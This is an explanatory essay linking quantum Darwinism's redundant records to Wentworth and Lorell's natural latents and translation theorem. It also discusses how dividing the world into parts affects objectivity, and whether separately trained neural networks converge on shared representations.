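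Arda Batın Tank, a physicist at Yeditepe University in Istanbul, proposed a count based on individual fragments. In *Functional Information in Quantum Darwinism* (2025), Tank calls a fragment adequate if

χ(F) ≥ (1 − δ)H(S).

With δ = 0.1, an adequate fragment's Holevo information is at least 90% of the system's entropy. Unlike the threshold in R_δ, this one depends on the system's entropy, so an environment full of bad records can't meet it.

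Tank counts records by sampling fragments of different sizes and finding the smallest size, m*, at which at least half of the fragments are adequate. The count is N/m*, where N is the number of parts in the environment. In a simulation of spins with randomly varying interaction strengths, the count rose quickly and then levelled off at N, or one adequate record per spin. A stricter tolerance delayed the rise but didn't lower the final count.

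Fragments sampled at random may share some spins, which inflates the count. Tank corrects for this by multiplying the count by (1 − η)/(1 + η), where η is the average proportion of spins that two fragments have in common. If they share a fifth of their spins, the count falls by a third. The correction doesn't account for different spins that carry the same error. Tank suggests allowing for such correlations by replacing N with a smaller, effective number of parts, but leaves estimating that number to future work.

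### One well and a thousand test results

A classical example shows how much the missing correction can matter. Suppose a town's well is equally likely to be clean or contaminated, so there is one bit to know. A thousand residents each test the water with a separate kit. Each kit is right 90% of the time, and the kits' errors are independent.

One result carries 0.53 bits of information about the well, three carry 0.86, four carry 0.92, and all 1,000 carry almost exactly one bit. With δ = 0.1, a fragment needs 0.9 bits, so it takes four results, and the redundancy is 1,000/4 = 250. Suppose the residents form 250 groups of four, and each group goes with its majority, tossing a coin to break ties. About seven groups will typically be wrong, and the others will outvote them.

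If only one resident tests the water and the other 999 copy the result, any one record contains everything that the thousand contain, so the redundancy rises to 1,000. Yet all the records together carry only 0.53 bits about the well, because the test is wrong one time in ten and every copy repeats the error.

Completeness fails because 0.53 bits is far short of one. Strong independence also fails. If we know that the well is clean, we can learn nothing more about one kit's result from another's. But we can still work out exactly what every copy shows from any one of them, so any two copies share 0.47 bits. For all 1,000 records, the corrected formula gives about 469 bits instead of zero.

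The town's 1,000 records pass both tests if we ask about the report of what one kit showed, instead of about the well. The report was equally likely to be "clean" or "contaminated", so it has one bit of entropy, and every copy carries that whole bit. Once we know the report, the copies share no further information.

Copying is often only partial. Suppose ten residents test the water and 100 people write down each result. Ten independent results carry more than 0.99 bits, so the records are nearly complete. The redundancy is 200, because five records chosen at random usually come from enough different kits. Tank's count is 250, the same as for 1,000 separate kits, because just over half of all groups of four records come from four different kits. But the ten independent results are enough for only two groups of four.

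| | 1,000 separate kits | One kit, 1,000 records | Ten kits, 100 records each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information in all the records | about 1 bit | 0.53 bits | about 1 bit |
| Redundancy, δ = 0.1 | 250 | 1,000 | 200 |
| Count of adequate fragments (Tank) | 250 | 0 | 250 |
| Independent, given the state of the well | yes | no | no |

Strong independence is the only condition that exposes the partial copying, but it is hard to check. It concerns the correlations that remain once we know the fact, and people usually consult records because they don't know it. The rate at which records disagree can provide a clue. Two independent kits, each with a 10% error rate, give different results 18% of the time, so if 1,000 results from such kits never differ, they probably have a common source.

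That inference requires knowing the error rate. Without it, 1,000 matching records could come from 1,000 excellent tests or from one poor test that everybody copied, and we can only tell which by tracing where the records came from. We also need to trace the sources of agreement among AI models trained on shared data, or among related cultures.

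## How redundant records make a concept translatable between minds

Two observers can agree on every reading and still think about the world in different terms. An AI might forecast the weather as well as any meteorologist without having a concept that corresponds to "cold front". The philosopher W. V. O. Quine popularised the general problem that two theories can make the same testable predictions and have completely different internal structures. Redundant records explain why observers agree about readings, but agreement about concepts needs a further argument, which John Wentworth and David Lorell have supplied.

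### Information that survives a long journey

The argument grew out of an earlier result of Wentworth's. *The Telephone Theorem* treats the physical world as a game of Telephone, in which players whisper a message down a line. For example, the temperature of a toaster reaches a sensor across the room through many layers of air. Let M₀ be the state of the toaster and M₁, M₂ and so on the states of successive layers. Each layer gets its information about the toaster from the layer before, so the mutual information I(M₀;Mₙ) can fall but can't rise as n increases. It also can't fall below zero, so it must approach a limit. Near that limit, each layer passes on almost all the information about the toaster that it received. Over a long distance, information about the toaster either gets through nearly intact or disappears.

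The theorem also shows that information can pass perfectly from one layer to the next only through a quantity on which the two layers always agree, such as the total energy in Wentworth's box of gas.

A collection of copies can preserve information that no single copy preserves well. Suppose someone cuts a string to match another, with a typical error of one millimetre, then throws the original away and repeats the process with the new string. After 100 rounds, the typical error has grown to ten millimetres. If they instead cut two copies of every string in each round, individual strings get worse just as quickly, but the typical error in the average length of all the strings never exceeds one millimetre, because the errors of separate copies partly cancel.

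One reader called the theorem close to a tautology, since it proves little more than that nobody can keep losing information forever. Jenner, Lang and Chan make the more practical objection that the theorem describes what happens at infinite distance, while most useful concepts matter at moderate distances. For example, the speed of a spinning gear matters to someone standing beside it but is irrelevant in another galaxy.

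In *Abstractions as Redundant Information* (2022), Wentworth bases his account of concepts on the observation that information which travels far must be present in every layer along the way. In his example, again a gear, you can work out how fast the whole gear is turning from any small patch of its metal, but you can learn almost nothing about atoms on the far side from the vibration of one atom. Jenner, Lang and Chan's redundant information hypothesis is that natural abstractions are functions of information that a system carries in many places, such as the gear's speed.

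To isolate this information, Wentworth proposed erasing one part of a system at a time and redrawing it at random, using the probabilities that the other parts imply. With Ann's coin and the card on which she writes the result, we redraw the coin from the card, then the card from the coin, and so on. If Ann never makes mistakes, the original result survives indefinitely. If she is wrong one time in ten, the latest value after 20 redraws matches the original only about 51% of the time. Wentworth said he was aiming for a physicist's standard of rigour, and he left some difficult questions about infinite limits to mathematicians. Natural latents avoid those limits.

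### Mediation and redundancy

Let X₁ and X₂ be two observations and let Λ be a latent variable. Mediation requires

P(X₁,X₂|Λ) = P(X₁|Λ) P(X₂|Λ),

or equivalently I(X₁;X₂|Λ) = 0. Once we know Λ, neither observation tells us anything more about the other. The redundancy condition requires two functions f₁ and f₂ such that

Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂),

so that either observation is enough to work out Λ. In quantum Darwinism, redundancy is a number of copies. Here it is a condition that a latent satisfies or fails, and two copies are enough. A natural latent satisfies both conditions.

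The standard example is the temperature of a gas at equilibrium in a fixed container. Let X₁ and X₂ be the positions and velocities of all the molecules in two well-separated regions. Each region contains enough molecules to give a very precise estimate of the temperature, so redundancy holds approximately. Mediation also holds approximately, because collisions have scrambled everything else. Once we know the temperature, we can learn practically nothing about one region from the details of the other.

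Other descriptions of the gas satisfy only one condition. We can find out whether the gas is hotter than 20 °C by measuring either region, but the answer doesn't account for everything the regions share. Among gases hotter than 20 °C, a very hot left side still makes a very hot right side more likely. The complete state of the left region satisfies mediation trivially, because someone who already knows it can't learn any more about the left region from the right one. But no amount of measurement on the right would reveal that complete state.

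### Alice, Bob and the translation theorem

In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) imagine two agents, Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions about X₁ and X₂. Each has a latent that satisfies mediation, so it fully explains why the observations are correlated, but the two latents can otherwise be as different as we like. In an example from *Why Care About Natural Latents?*, Alice explains a list of numbers as rolls of a biased die, while Bob predicts them with a large neural network. Wentworth and Lorell ask when Alice can be sure that her latent is a function of Bob's, so that anyone who knows the value of his can in principle work out the value of hers.

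Their main theorem is that if Λ satisfies mediation and Λ′ satisfies redundancy, then Λ′ is a function of Λ. This is because Λ acts as the only pipe between X₁ and X₂, so anything we can learn from each end separately must have gone through it.

In the exact case, mediation means that X₁ and X₂ are independent once we know the value of Λ, so f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂) are independent too. Both equal Λ′, so Λ′ is independent of itself given Λ. This is possible only if Λ′ has a single possible value, since otherwise learning f₁(X₁) would help us predict f₂(X₂). Each value of Λ therefore allows only one value of Λ′.

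Real latents rarely satisfy the conditions exactly, so Wentworth and Lorell measure how far they fall short. The error in mediation is ε_med = I(X₁;X₂|Λ), the information that the observations still share once we know Λ. The errors in redundancy are ε₁ = H(Λ′|X₁) and ε₂ = H(Λ′|X₂), the uncertainty about Λ′ that remains after each observation. Wentworth and Lorell give a proof with diagrams, but we can also get the bound from the rules for entropy:

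H(Λ′|Λ) = I(Λ′;X₁|Λ) + H(Λ′|X₁,Λ) ≤ (ε_med + ε₂) + ε₁.

The last term on the left side of the inequality is at most ε₁, because knowing Λ as well as X₁ can't increase uncertainty. The term before it measures what X₁ and Λ′ share once we know Λ. They can share at most what X₁ and X₂ still have in common, which is ε_med, plus whatever part of Λ′ isn't in X₂, which is at most ε₂. Small errors in the conditions therefore cause only a small error in the translation.

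If Alice's latent is natural, the theorem applies directly. Hers satisfies redundancy and Bob's satisfies mediation, so hers is a function of his.

Wentworth and Lorell also prove the converse. Suppose Alice wants a guarantee that her latent will translate, whichever latent Bob uses. Bob could use X₁ itself, because X₁ trivially satisfies mediation, so Alice's latent must be a function of X₁. He could equally use X₂, so her latent must also be a function of X₂. Together these requirements are the redundancy condition. So among latents that fully explain the correlation, only natural ones are certain to translate.

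Whether the gas is hotter than 20 °C is not a natural latent, but Bob's latent must still contain the answer, because the main theorem requires only that the thing being translated be redundant. An alignment target might well be a coarse fact of this kind. Mediation, the requirement that a latent fully explain the correlation, ensures that Alice's latent contains everything that both observations reveal. If Bob's latent also satisfies redundancy, each of them can translate the other's, and their latents differ only in labelling, like temperatures in Celsius and Fahrenheit. *(Approximately) Deterministic Natural Latents* shows that approximate latents of this kind leave little uncertainty about each other.

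### Two batches of coin flips

Wentworth and Lorell illustrate the theorem with a coin whose bias, its probability of landing heads, is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. Carol flips it 1,000 times and works out the median, which shows whether heads or tails was more common, then does the same with another 1,000 flips. The two batches of flips are X₁ and X₂, the bias is Λ, and the median of the first batch is Λ′.

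The bias satisfies mediation exactly, because separate flips of the same coin are independent once we know its bias. The median nearly satisfies redundancy. The first batch determines it completely, and the second batch leaves 0.058 bits of uncertainty about it on average. Almost all of that comes from coins that are close to fair. A thousand flips determine the bias to within about 0.03, and about 6% of possible coins are within 0.03 of one half. For those coins, the median is not much more predictable than a single toss.

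With a redundancy error of 0.058 bits for each batch, the bound is

0 + 2 × 0.058 ≈ 0.12 bits.

Someone who knows the bias therefore has at most 0.12 bits of uncertainty about the median. We can halve this bound by using the first batch's actual error, which is zero. The true uncertainty is about 0.04 bits.

A coin's bias obviously predicts whether heads will win, but the bound applies to every latent that makes the two batches independent, including one inside a neural network whose designers never thought about bias.

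The example also shows how approximate a natural latent can be. The two batches share about 3.9 bits of information, and the median accounts for less than one of them, so it fails mediation badly. A similar example in the discussion of *$500 Bounty Problem* keeps only the first bit of the bias, which indicates whether it is above or below one half. With Carol's coin, that bit would also leave about 2.9 bits unexplained. The exact bias accounts for all the shared information, but one batch isn't enough to determine it exactly.

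As a compromise, we can ask only which tenth of the range from 0 to 1 contains the bias. One batch of flips leaves about 0.3 bits of uncertainty about the answer, and knowing the answer still leaves about 1 bit of correlation between the batches. With twentieths, the uncertainty rises to about 0.6 bits and the correlation falls to about 0.4 bits. More flips don't remove this trade-off, because they also reveal finer differences in the bias. The uncertainty and remaining correlation become small only relative to the information the batches share, which keeps growing. The same applies to other continuous quantities, including temperature.

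### When a natural latent exists

An exact natural latent exists only if some function of X₁ always equals some function of X₂ and the observations are independent once we know that shared value. Even occasional errors can rule one out. Suppose Ann writes down the wrong result one time in ten. All four combinations of coin and card can then occur, so a function of the coin can always match a function of the card only if both are constant. But the coin and card usually agree, and knowing a constant doesn't make them independent, so they have no exact natural latent.

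Pooling noisy records often helps. In the town where 1,000 residents tested a well with separate kits, no single result settled whether the water was clean, but the first 500 results practically settle it, and so do the last 500. The kits' errors are independent, so the state of the well is very nearly a natural latent over the two halves. Wentworth and Lorell recommend such grouping for another reason. Their bounds get worse as the number of observations increases, so they treat 1,000 rolls of a die as two observations of 500 rolls each.

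If all the residents copy the result of one kit, the natural latent is that result. Any two minds that can explain why the records match must then share the concept of the kit's result, but the theorem doesn't imply that either has a correct belief about the water.

Wentworth and Lorell also define a weaker version, which they call a stochastic natural latent. It still requires mediation, but each observation only has to reveal as much about the latent as both observations together, even if that isn't enough to determine the latent's value. A reader gave the example of a bathroom mirror that fogs at certain temperatures and a person who gets goose pimples at the same temperatures. Once we have seen the mirror, we learn almost nothing more about the temperature from the person's skin, but we still don't know what the temperature is. In the forum version of *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and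 Lorell write that they used stochastic latents in an earlier paper and found the resulting guarantees much less satisfying.

*(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)* (2025) announced a proof that whenever an approximate stochastic latent exists, a deterministic one, which each observation does reveal, exists with a comparable error. Jeremy Gillen and Alfred Harwood found a flaw in the proof. In *Redux Stochastic Natural Latent Implies Deterministic*, Lorell (2026) used AI models to prove the result in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The proof shows that the total error of the best deterministic latent is at most 1,771 times that of the stochastic one.

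Other contributors have since reduced the factor to 96. It can't be lower than about 1.95, and numerical tests suggest it is around 2. With a factor of 96, a stochastic latent with a total error of 0.01 bits guarantees only that some deterministic latent has an error below 0.96 bits, which is little help if the concept contains one bit. The translation theorem uses deterministic latents from the start, so it doesn't depend on this result.

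### Comparing natural latents with quantum records

The conditions for a natural latent are very similar to those physicists use for objectivity. Riedel noticed a general resemblance between the two fields, but neither he nor Wentworth and Lorell matched the conditions one by one, so the table is a reconstruction from the two sets of definitions.

| Quantum records | Natural latents |
|---|---|
| Fragment of the environment | Observation |
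| Pointer observable | Latent variable |
| Perfectly distinguishable records: each fragment reveals the pointer state | Redundancy condition: each observation reveals the latent |
| Strong independence: fragments share only information about the system | Mediation: observations are independent once we know the latent |

When the fragments are classical, the match is exact. The formula for spectrum broadcast structure then becomes

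P(i,x₁,…,x_F) = pᵢ P(x₁|i) … P(x_F|i),

where i is the pointer state and xₖ is what fragment k shows. The product form is mediation. Since the records are perfectly distinguishable, no xₖ can occur with two different values of i, which is the redundancy condition.

The two theories also have similar theorems. Ollivier and colleagues found that one observable, π, is the most detailed of those with complete and redundant records. A natural latent likewise contains everything that each observation reveals on its own.

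Requiring redundant records excludes far more candidates in quantum physics than in the classical case, because observables that don't commute can't both have redundant records. Any classical information can be copied as often as we like. Every patch of a gear can reveal both the gear's temperature and its speed, and the natural latent then includes both.

Jenner, Lang and Chan point out that the mathematics they reviewed defines redundant information as a whole, without dividing it into separate concepts. The gear's speed plus three times its temperature is just as redundant as its speed, but nobody would call the sum a natural concept. Wentworth has since made some progress. In *The Plan − 2025 Update*, he describes separating a summary of an electronic circuit into wires and transistors by looking for parts of the summary that are natural latents over different pieces of the circuit.

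In Le and Olaya-Castro's example of objectivity without strong independence, every fragment reveals the system's state, but the fragments also agree on which of two possible numbers appeared. The natural latent is therefore the number rather than the state, which shows how the bundle can differ from the property we had in mind. Bob can still work out the state from his own latent, but a search for natural latents would first find the number, which is the finer concept.

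Natural latents also lack a law that selects them, whereas in Zurek's account the interaction with the environment selects the pointer states. A natural latent depends on a probability distribution over whatever observations Alice and Bob have chosen. The laws of motion largely fix that distribution for a gas, but nobody has an equation that fixes it for a friendship or a contract.

The definition of a natural latent also has no counterpart to the completeness condition, which compares the records with the system they are about. The definition compares observations only with one another and with the latent, so a thousand copies of one faulty test can satisfy it perfectly.

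### From shared records to shared concepts

Quantum Darwinism explains why people who read different fragments get the same answer. The translation theorem shows that any full explanation of this agreement must contain that answer. Alice can use her own model alone to check whether her latent is natural, and if it is, she knows something about what Bob's model contains.

*Why Care About Natural Latents?* applies this to interpretability. Suppose a researcher finds a set of activations in Bob's network that makes the first 100 numbers independent of the next 100. Those activations must encode the die's bias, possibly along with much else. If the researcher can also estimate the activations from either set of numbers, then they are equivalent to the bias and contain almost nothing else. This second test matters for using the concept as an alignment target, because a network that stored all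 100 numbers would also encode the bias, but an engineer would find no separate representation of it to point to.

The theorem doesn't show that minds will form natural latents as separate concepts, but Wentworth and Lorell offer two intuitive reasons to expect that they will. A natural latent is the smallest summary that fully explains the correlation between the two observations, so a mind with limited memory has a reason to use it. It is also the largest summary that survives the loss of either observation, which would suit a mind that can't rely on any single input. When Jenner, Lang and Chan reviewed the programme in 2023, it had no theorem showing that training or evolution would produce shared concepts.

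The guarantee also requires Alice and Bob to make the same predictions about X₁ and X₂. They can disagree about everything else and can have learned from different data. But if an AI can detect correlations between two regions of a gas and humans can't, their predictions about those regions differ and the theorem doesn't apply. A more capable AI is more likely to violate this requirement.

Alice and Bob must also agree on how to divide the world into observations, which is itself a difficult problem. Translation also requires that Bob have some latent that explains the correlation, and that a natural latent exist. *Why Care About Natural Latents?* predicts that most everyday concepts, such as cars and trees, will turn out to be structures that combine several latents, each natural under different conditions. Wentworth and Lorell were still trying to build such structures for simple models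 of how things fall into categories. One critic of *The Plan − 2025 Update* compares asking for a formula for good concepts to asking for a formula for a strong economy, and thinks the work so far explains only toy cases.

Even where all the assumptions hold, the translation may be impractical. Under the theorem, Alice's latent is a function of Bob's, but there may be no practical way to compute that function. Jenner, Lang and Chan give the example of a code that is easy to apply and practically impossible to reverse. The coded message contains all the information in the original, so the mutual information is as high as it can be, but someone with only the coded message can't read it. Bob's network could in principle encode a concept in a similar way. *The Plan − 2025 Update* acknowledges that natural latents reveal much more about which information a mind needs than about how the mind represents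 it. An engineer who wants to point an AI at a concept has to know both.

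## Whether the result depends on how the world is divided

To count records, we first have to decide where one record ends and the next begins. Quantum Darwinism starts by dividing the world into a system and an environment, and the environment into fragments. Natural latents start from a division into observations. If other divisions are just as legitimate and make other properties redundant, the count depends on which division the observer chooses, so it can't be a test of objectivity.

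Four digits are enough to show how this can happen. They form a square with two rows and two columns. Each digit is 0 or 1, chosen at random, except that the number of 1s must be even. For example, the top row might be 0 1 and the bottom row 1 0.

Suppose Ann sees the top row and Bob sees the bottom row. Ann's two digits differ, and so do Bob's. They will always agree on whether their digits match, because an even total means either both rows have matching digits or neither does. The rows therefore hold two perfect copies of one fact.

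If we instead cut the square down the middle, Ann gets the left column and Bob the right. They will always agree about whether the digits in a column match, but neither can tell whether the digits in a row match. Ann's column reads 0 1 from top to bottom, which fits equally well with rows that match (0 0 and 1 1) and rows that don't (0 1 and 1 0).

Each fact has two copies under one division and none under the other. Each fact is also an exact natural latent over the halves that reveal it, because once we know the fact, one half gives no further information about the other. Nothing in the digits makes one division better than the other.

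### Changing the frame or the variables

Changing the viewpoint can have the same effect as dividing the world differently. If a ferry is at one of two river banks, any passenger's position relative to the shore reveals which one. Relative to one of the passengers, the others are always in the same seats, so only the shore's position reveals where the ferry is.

Le, Mironowicz and Horodecki (2020), in *Blurred quantum Darwinism across quantum reference frames*, analysed the quantum version. In their simplest example, a system and the parts of its environment are either all at position 0 or all at position 1, so each part reveals where the system is. Relative to one of those parts, the system and the other parts are always at 0, and the information is in the position of the laboratory. They conclude that "objectivity is subjective across quantum reference frames".

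But this example is a special case. If the parts are irregularly positioned, the distances between them usually also differ between the two possibilities, so the records survive the change of frame. Le and colleagues show that the records are certain to survive when the positions are sharply defined and drawn at random from a continuous range. Records in evenly spaced parts, as in a crystal, are more easily lost. If each part is spread over a region instead of being at a point, the records blur, and an observer may need a larger fragment to read them.

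Jenner, Lang and Chan make the corresponding criticism of natural abstractions. They imagine two particles that are either both at positive positions or both at negative ones. Either particle's position is enough to determine the sign, so the sign is redundant. But physicists often describe two particles by their centre of mass and the distance between them. Only the centre of mass determines the sign, so the sign is no longer redundant, although the particles haven't changed. Listing a variable twice makes everything in it redundant, and merging two variables removes any redundancy between them. Jenner, Lang and Chan know of no good theory for finding the right variables. One choice may seem obviously right in many practical cases, but they consider it very speculative to rely on this.

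Some environments have no obvious parts. Le and Olaya-Castro (2018), in *Objectivity (or lack there of)*, studied a two-state system coupled to an environment that is a single object with many energy levels. They compared their own way of splitting this environment with an earlier method. Under the earlier method, quantum Darwinism could seem to emerge even when spectrum broadcast structure did not, and most of the information in the fragments was discord, which no observer could have read.

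### Fields's argument about prior agreement

Fields (2011), in *On the Ollivier-Poulin-Zurek definition of objectivity*, argues that observers can't discover the right division by looking. The definition rules out prior knowledge of the system and prior agreement between observers. In his example, two graduate students each report a reading of 5, but their agreement is significant only if they read the same gauge. Fields asks how they could establish this if quantum theory applies to everything and they may not assume that any object is already classical.

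The students might use "S" as a proper name, which refers to the gauge whatever anyone believes about it. They then can't define S as the thing that reads 5, and have to show that the light reaching each of them carries a record of the same object. But each student can access only their own fragment of the environment. If one of them manipulates the gauge to check, this disturbs the records they were trying to compare.

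"S" could instead abbreviate a description, such as "the system that can vary in these particular ways". The students can't use the definition to establish the properties in the description, because that would be circular. They can use it to establish a further property, such as the reading, but only after showing that the thing they measured fits the description and includes nothing else. They can't show this from a distance either. Fields cites Edward Moore's 1956 proof that a receiver can't determine which machine sent a set of signals without making assumptions about the possible senders.

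Fields traces the difficulty to a symmetry of physics, which he calls decompositional equivalence. The laws of motion are the same wherever we draw the line between a system and its surroundings. We can apply them to a cannonball, to half of it, or to the Earth with all its cannonballs. In quantum theory, the operator H_U that governs the whole universe can be written as

H_U = H_S + H_E + H_SE

for any choice of system S, where the three terms govern the system, its environment and their interaction. So if H_U writes records of the cannonball into the surrounding light, Fields argues, it also writes records of every other collection of particles, including overlapping and scattered ones. A hundred particles already form about 10³⁰ different collections. No fragment is large enough to hold a separate record of each, so the state of any fragment is compatible with a vast number of different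 systems. If some boundaries are preferred, Fields concludes, they are "preferred by us". The definition is then circular, because the observers have supplied what they were supposed to discover.

Zurek takes it as an axiom that the universe consists of systems. Fields replies that the axiom would have to list which systems, and that we have no evidence that the universe's laws respect such a list.

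This is a strong argument against the claim that objectivity emerges from quantum theory with no further input, but a weaker one against using redundancy as a filter. The laws may not favour any particular boundaries, but the number of readable records still depends on which boundaries are chosen. Light carries many copies of a chair's position but none of the velocity of one atom inside it. However, redundancy doesn't favour the chair over a contrived object, such as the left half of the chair together with a nearby cup, because the same photons record both.

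The students can also do better in practice than Fields's argument suggests. One student can cover the gauge with a cloth while the other watches it disappear from view. They must assume they can recognise the cloth and each other, so Fields's point still holds, but these assumptions are modest.

### Why this resembles the pointers problem

The pointers problem is similar. It is the difficulty of finding what one mind's latent variables correspond to outside that mind. An AI could agree with a woman about every feature of her brother's face and voice and still not know which thing her wish for his happiness is about.

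Fields's two options also apply here. If "his happiness" is a proper name for some state of her brother, she can't show the AI that state directly. If it is a description, anything that fits it counts, including a convincing fake smile. Fields imagines the physicist Eugene Wigner returning to a laboratory where he left a friend. If Wigner identifies his friend by description, he would accept anyone who fits his criteria, including a skilled impostor.

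The AI is worse off than the students in one respect. Both students have the concept of a gauge, but the AI may have no concept that matches hers. However, an AI and its makers are allowed to settle many references in advance, as people do when they point at things and name them. The practical question is how much they have to settle before counting records becomes useful.

### The choice of variables in a gas

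Even for Wentworth's gas in a box, which looks like the safest case, physicists make a choice when they group many detailed states and treat them as one. This is called coarse-graining.

The standard definition of a gas's entropy counts the microscopic states compatible with its large-scale properties. In classical mechanics, there are infinitely many such states because positions and velocities vary continuously. To get a finite number, physicists divide the range of positions and velocities into cells and count those, but classical mechanics doesn't fix the size of the cells. Physicists can't avoid this choice by calculating entropy from the exact probability distribution, because that entropy stays constant, while the entropy of a real gas increases as the gas approaches equilibrium. A critic of the natural abstraction hypothesis argued in 2026 that nature therefore doesn't determine the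 variables of a gas, and that observers with other interests or instruments could choose different ones.

The argument works better for entropy than for the variables Wentworth relies on. Energy, particle number and volume don't depend on the cells. Temperature doesn't depend on their size either, for a fixed amount of gas. Doubling the volume of every cell halves the number of cells at every energy. Entropy is the logarithm of that number, so it shifts by a constant, and temperature depends only on how entropy changes with energy. Quantum mechanics also provides a natural cell size.

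The choice of which differences to track is harder to dismiss. Suppose a partitioned box holds neon-20 in its left half and neon-22, a slightly heavier form of the same element, in its right half, at the same temperature and pressure. When the partition is removed, a chemist who can't distinguish the two forms will report that nothing happened, but a chemist with a mass spectrometer will see two gases mixing and will need extra variables to describe it. The first chemist's summary is accurate but incomplete, and an AI with better instruments than its makers could find their summaries incomplete in the same way.

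### Replies from locality

Ollivier and colleagues anticipated the objection that their result depends on how the environment is divided, and called the division "a priori arbitrary". In their companion paper, they concede that a different division could make different observables redundant.

They reply in part that their theorem about redundant observables holds for any given division. Observers don't need to divide the environment in the same way, as long as they monitor pieces that don't overlap. The details of the division also matter little when only typical behaviour is of interest. Regrouping the photons that have bounced off a chair may change the number of copies from 1,000 to 900, but the chair's position remains redundant. This is convincing for photons, but not for the square of digits, which has no typical division. The four digits can be paired by row, column or diagonal, and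 each pairing makes a different fact redundant.

For such cases they appeal to locality, the principle that things interact directly only with what is near them. The forces of nature are local, and observers occupy different places and can read only what reaches them. If the top row of the square is in one room and the bottom row in another, the rows are the fragments people actually have. Locality also favours the separate positions of the two particles over their centre of mass. Someone standing beside one particle can read its position, but needs information from both places to work out the centre of mass. Ollivier and colleagues add that the measurement problem disappears if the universe can't be divided into subsystems, so the existence of some division seems a modest assumption.

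Riedel (2017), in *Classical Branch Structure from Spatial Redundancy in a Many-Body Wavefunction*, investigates how much can be derived from locality without a preferred system or observer. He assumes only that the world consists of microscopic sites in space, and looks for branches, the components of a quantum state that behave like separate classical outcomes.

Redundancy isn't enough to identify them. Riedel's counterexample is the Shor code, a quantum relative of the square of digits. Its qubits can be arranged in a grid of any size so that every row holds a record of one observable and every column holds a record of another, yet the two observables don't commute. This is consistent with the earlier result for overlapping fragments, because the product of the two redundancies equals the number of parts rather than exceeding it.

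The conflict is possible because every row crosses every column. Riedel proved that all the observables in a set are compatible and define a single set of branches if, for every pair of them, no two records of one together touch all the records of the other. One way to ensure this is to choose a length and consider only observables with at least three records that are small and far apart compared with that length. A record of one observable can then touch at most one record of another, so any two records leave at least one untouched. Riedel suggests, not too seriously, a length of about 20 centimetres, the size of a human brain.

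Nobody has explained where this length should come from. The problem is hard to avoid because, for any arrangement of one observable's records, an incompatible observable can have records in the same arrangement on a larger scale.

In *Wavefunction branches demand a definition!*, Riedel (2025) admits that physicists still use their expertise to choose variables case by case. Even the list of objects changes as things form and break apart. He asks what computer program could find the branches from a complete description of all the atoms, without being told which of them belong to a coffee cup.

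He reviews two proposals that use no preferred variables. Both depend on the number of elementary operations, such as those on neighbouring sites, needed to turn one quantum state into another. Jordan Taylor and Ian McCulloch look for components that are easy to tell apart but very hard to make interfere, but the same state can have several incompatible sets of them. Don Weingarten's definition gives a unique answer, but it contains an adjustable number that sets a length scale, which again leaves a length unexplained.

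A system and its environment needn't be in different places, either. In *Emergent classicality and wavefunction branching in an isolated quantum many-body system*, Pilatowsky-Cameo, Cotler and colleagues (2026) simulated a collection of spins with no outside environment. They treated the combined spin as the system and the microscopic arrangement of the same spins as its environment. With 200 spins, the combined spin had 197 distinguishable states and the arrangement had 19,700. When they added slight irregularities to the forces, the combined spin behaved like a classical object, and different histories left distinguishable records in the arrangement.

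This division comes from symmetry instead of location, which is encouraging for anyone interested in properties that have no particular location. But Pilatowsky-Cameo and colleagues take the individual spins as given. They also let every spin interact with every other, which is unrealistic, and they don't count how many observers could read the records. Someone who measures only the combined spin can't read the records.

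### Promises and harms

Locality probably settles enough for chairs and trees. Concepts such as promise and harm are harder, because it isn't clear where a promise is.

Suppose Ann promises to repay Bob £100 by Friday. The records of her promise are in particular places, including a message on Bob's phone and the memory of a friend who overheard. Locality therefore identifies the fragments, but not what they record. If Ann were an actor saying the same words on a stage, 500 people in the audience could have perfect records of the words, although she would have promised nothing. Whether the words make a promise depends on the setting and on conventions spread across a whole society. An observer needs to know that the setting and conventions belong together with the words, which is the kind of prior agreement that Fields describes.

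Harm involves a comparison with what would otherwise have happened. A surgeon who amputates a leg to save a patient's life and an attacker who cuts one off may leave similar wounds, but the patient would have died without the operation, and a death that didn't happen leaves no records of its own.

Other cases can sometimes supply the missing comparison, but the result then depends heavily on how the evidence is grouped. Say a factory's fumes double the rate of a lung disease in the nearest town from 10 to 20 cases per 1,000 people, while the rate in a town upwind stays at 10, and nobody knows the normal rate. Researchers who each sample several thousand people from both towns will almost all find the difference. But if the evidence is divided by town, each researcher will have one rate and nothing to compare it with, so none of them can detect the harm.

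The appeal to locality also assumes that observers are confined to different places. This describes witnesses at a scene better than an AI trained on records from millions of places, even though people selected most of those records. Such an AI might detect facts that no person on the spot could, just as someone who sees only one row of the square can't tell whether its columns match. For concepts like promise and harm, the AI's makers would have to decide which records belong together before counting copies, so the count would measure how widely readable the concept is under their own grouping.

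## Whether separately trained AI models find the same concepts

The translation theorem implies that minds with matching predictions share certain information, but not that they store it as separate, recognisable concepts. Researchers can check whether trained neural networks store it this way by giving many networks the same inputs, recording what happens inside each one and comparing the results.

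### Comparing two models' internal numbers

A network turns each input into a list of numbers, called its representation or embedding of that input. We can't compare two models' lists number by number, because one model may use 768 numbers and another 8,192, in an arbitrary order. Researchers instead compare how each model arranges a whole set of inputs. If a model turns input i into the list f(xᵢ), the similarity of two inputs is

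K(i,j) = ⟨f(xᵢ), f(xⱼ)⟩,

the inner product of their lists, which is large when the lists follow the same pattern.

One common score measures how many nearest neighbours two models share. In a set of 1,024 photographs, for example, each model has a list of the ten others it places closest to a given photograph. If the two lists have three photographs in common, the given photograph scores 0.3, and the final score is the average over all 1,024. Two unrelated models would score about 0.01. Another score, centred kernel alignment (CKA), compares the models' complete tables of similarities, much as a correlation coefficient compares two columns of figures, so it depends on how similar the inputs are and not only on which ones are closest.

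Both scores also work for models that take different kinds of input. A vision model can process the photographs while a language model processes their captions. We can then check whether photographs that are close together in the vision model's representations have captions that are close together in the language model's.

### The platonic representation hypothesis

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) proposed that neural networks trained on different data, for different purposes, are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The name refers to Plato's cave, where prisoners see only the shadows of real objects. In this analogy, images and text are the shadows, and the hypothesis is that large models increasingly recover the reality that produces them.

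Huh and colleagues compared 78 vision models and found that those that performed well on a wide range of tasks resembled one another, while weak models varied more. They then compared vision models with language models, using pictures and captions from Wikipedia. Language models that were better at predicting text shared more neighbours with the vision models, but even the best-matched models shared only about 16% of their neighbours. They left open whether the remaining difference was noise or a real disagreement.

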